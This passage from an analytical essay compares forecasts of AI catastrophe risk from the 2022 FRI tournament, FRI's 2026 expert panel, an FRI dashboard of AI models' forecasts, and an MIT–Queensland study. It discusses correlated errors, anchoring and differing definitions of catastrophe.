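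The correlation is probably not close to zero in either group. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, and the worried ones relied on some of the same writers. The superforecasters belong to a small community that has spent years discussing how to forecast. Members of both groups also spent months reading their teammates' reasoning.

Once the correlation between forecasters' errors reaches 0.3, having three times as many people hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3 independent forecasters. A skeptic therefore gains little by pointing out that 88 superforecasters outnumber 29 experts. If the superforecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5 and the experts' 0.3, the experts would provide more information. But an advocate can't argue that 29 specialists are unlikely to share a mistake, because people who learned about a danger from the same few sources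 could easily do so.

### FRI's expert panel

New forecasts by different people would be better evidence than more articles about the old ones. FRI has collected some through a panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. In May and June 2026 FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, and in September it asked AI models similar questions. The table compares the median answers with those from the tournament.

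| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel is not fully independent of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran both, and Tetlock worked on both. The panel's 60 superforecasters come from Good Judgment and from the government-funded contest in which Tetlock and his colleagues first used the term "superforecaster", according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. FRI drew on the same community in 2022. The figures of 2.4% and 2.13% may therefore be close largely because similar people, and perhaps some of the same people, answered both times.

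The experts are a better test because most of them must be new. The panel has more than 330, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry, while the tournament had only 80 experts in all fields. The panel experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half of the 12% from the tournament's AI experts, which supports the suspicion that the tournament had attracted unusually worried specialists. An advocate who quotes the 12% as expert opinion should also mention the lower figure.

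The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also defines a catastrophe in almost the same way as the tournament did. Similar wording makes the two sets of answers easier to compare, but it repeats any fault in the original question. If asking for percentages makes people overstate tiny risks, it probably did so both times.

The panelists could have known the 2022 results, which had been public for nearly three years. People who have seen a number tend to stay close to it when they make their own estimate, an effect called anchoring. Someone who took the geometric mean of the tournament's two medians for each year (the square root of their product) would get 1.9% for 2050 and 5.1% for 2100, close to the 2% and 5% that the panel's experts gave.

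That match may be a coincidence. The same method gives 0.06% for 2030, far below the panel's 0.3%, and a broader group of experts could have reached lower figures without hearing of the tournament. FRI could test this by showing the 2022 medians to a random half of the panel before asking the question again.

FRI also asked the panel a question that was not in the tournament. FRI described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one.

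Those two answers are very close to the 2.13% and 12% from 2022, but FRI's follow-up to the tournament doesn't support the conclusion that its two groups differed only because they imagined different speeds of progress. When FRI asked both groups to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, the AI experts still thought extinction was six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

### Forecasts by AI models

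The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, that replaces the human forecasters with four AI models and reports the median of their answers. On 10 September 2026 the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. FRI presents the results as an additional source of evidence, partly because an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting benchmark in July.

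The models' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are much closer to those of the tournament's AI experts than to the 2026 panel's. The same is true of their forecast for catastrophes from any cause by 2100, which was 19%, compared with 20% from the tournament's experts and 10% from the panel's.

The models learned from enormous amounts of text, which probably included the tournament's results and many discussions of them. Their forecasts are therefore probably not independent of the experts' figures, although an advocate could treat this as confirmation by a completely different kind of forecaster. Each copy of The Economist's figures, including the one on a network-equipment seller's website, adds no evidence, but it may make a model slightly more likely to learn those numbers and draw on them when FRI asks for a forecast.

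The spread in the models' forecasts for 2050 is some evidence against simple copying. They ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which is wide if all four were repeating the same figure. Researchers could test for copying by getting forecasts from models whose training text ends before July 2023, when FRI published the medians. But those older models are also weaker forecasters, so a different answer might have another cause.

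Even without copying, four models from two companies don't provide four independent opinions, because they were probably trained on much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors were 0.7, they would count as about 1.3 independent forecasters.

The dashboard does weaken the argument of skeptics who rely on the superforecasters' record. A model has matched that record on FRI's benchmark, yet the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 across the dashboard's four models is about five times the superforecasters' 2.4%. Matching superforecasters on one benchmark doesn't make a model equally reliable about 2100, and some of the four may not have matched them. But the same doubt applies to the superforecasters, because their record also comes from questions that were answered early.

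FRI updates the dashboard's forecasts regularly, so a quoted figure needs a date. FRI's launch post gives 6% for 2050, while Harford's column of 22 October gives less than 5%. Both may have been right when they appeared.

### A study by other organizers

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a separate study in late 2025. According to IDM, experts rated each risk anonymously in three rounds and saw their colleagues' reasoning before revising their answers. FRI did not organize the study, so it is more likely to be independent evidence than the panel or the dashboard.

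The results sound far more alarming than the tournament's. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With practical precautions, the number of such risks fell to five.

But the study's threshold for catastrophic harm was much lower than the tournament's, which was about 800 million deaths. The study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe in the study but not in the tournament.

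The same people can give very different forecasts depending on how much harm a question specifies. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, but their forecasts for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date were 2% and 0.88%. An expert in the MIT and Queensland study could therefore put the chance of catastrophic harm from a risk above 10% and still agree with either the 0.38% or the 3% forecast for extinction.
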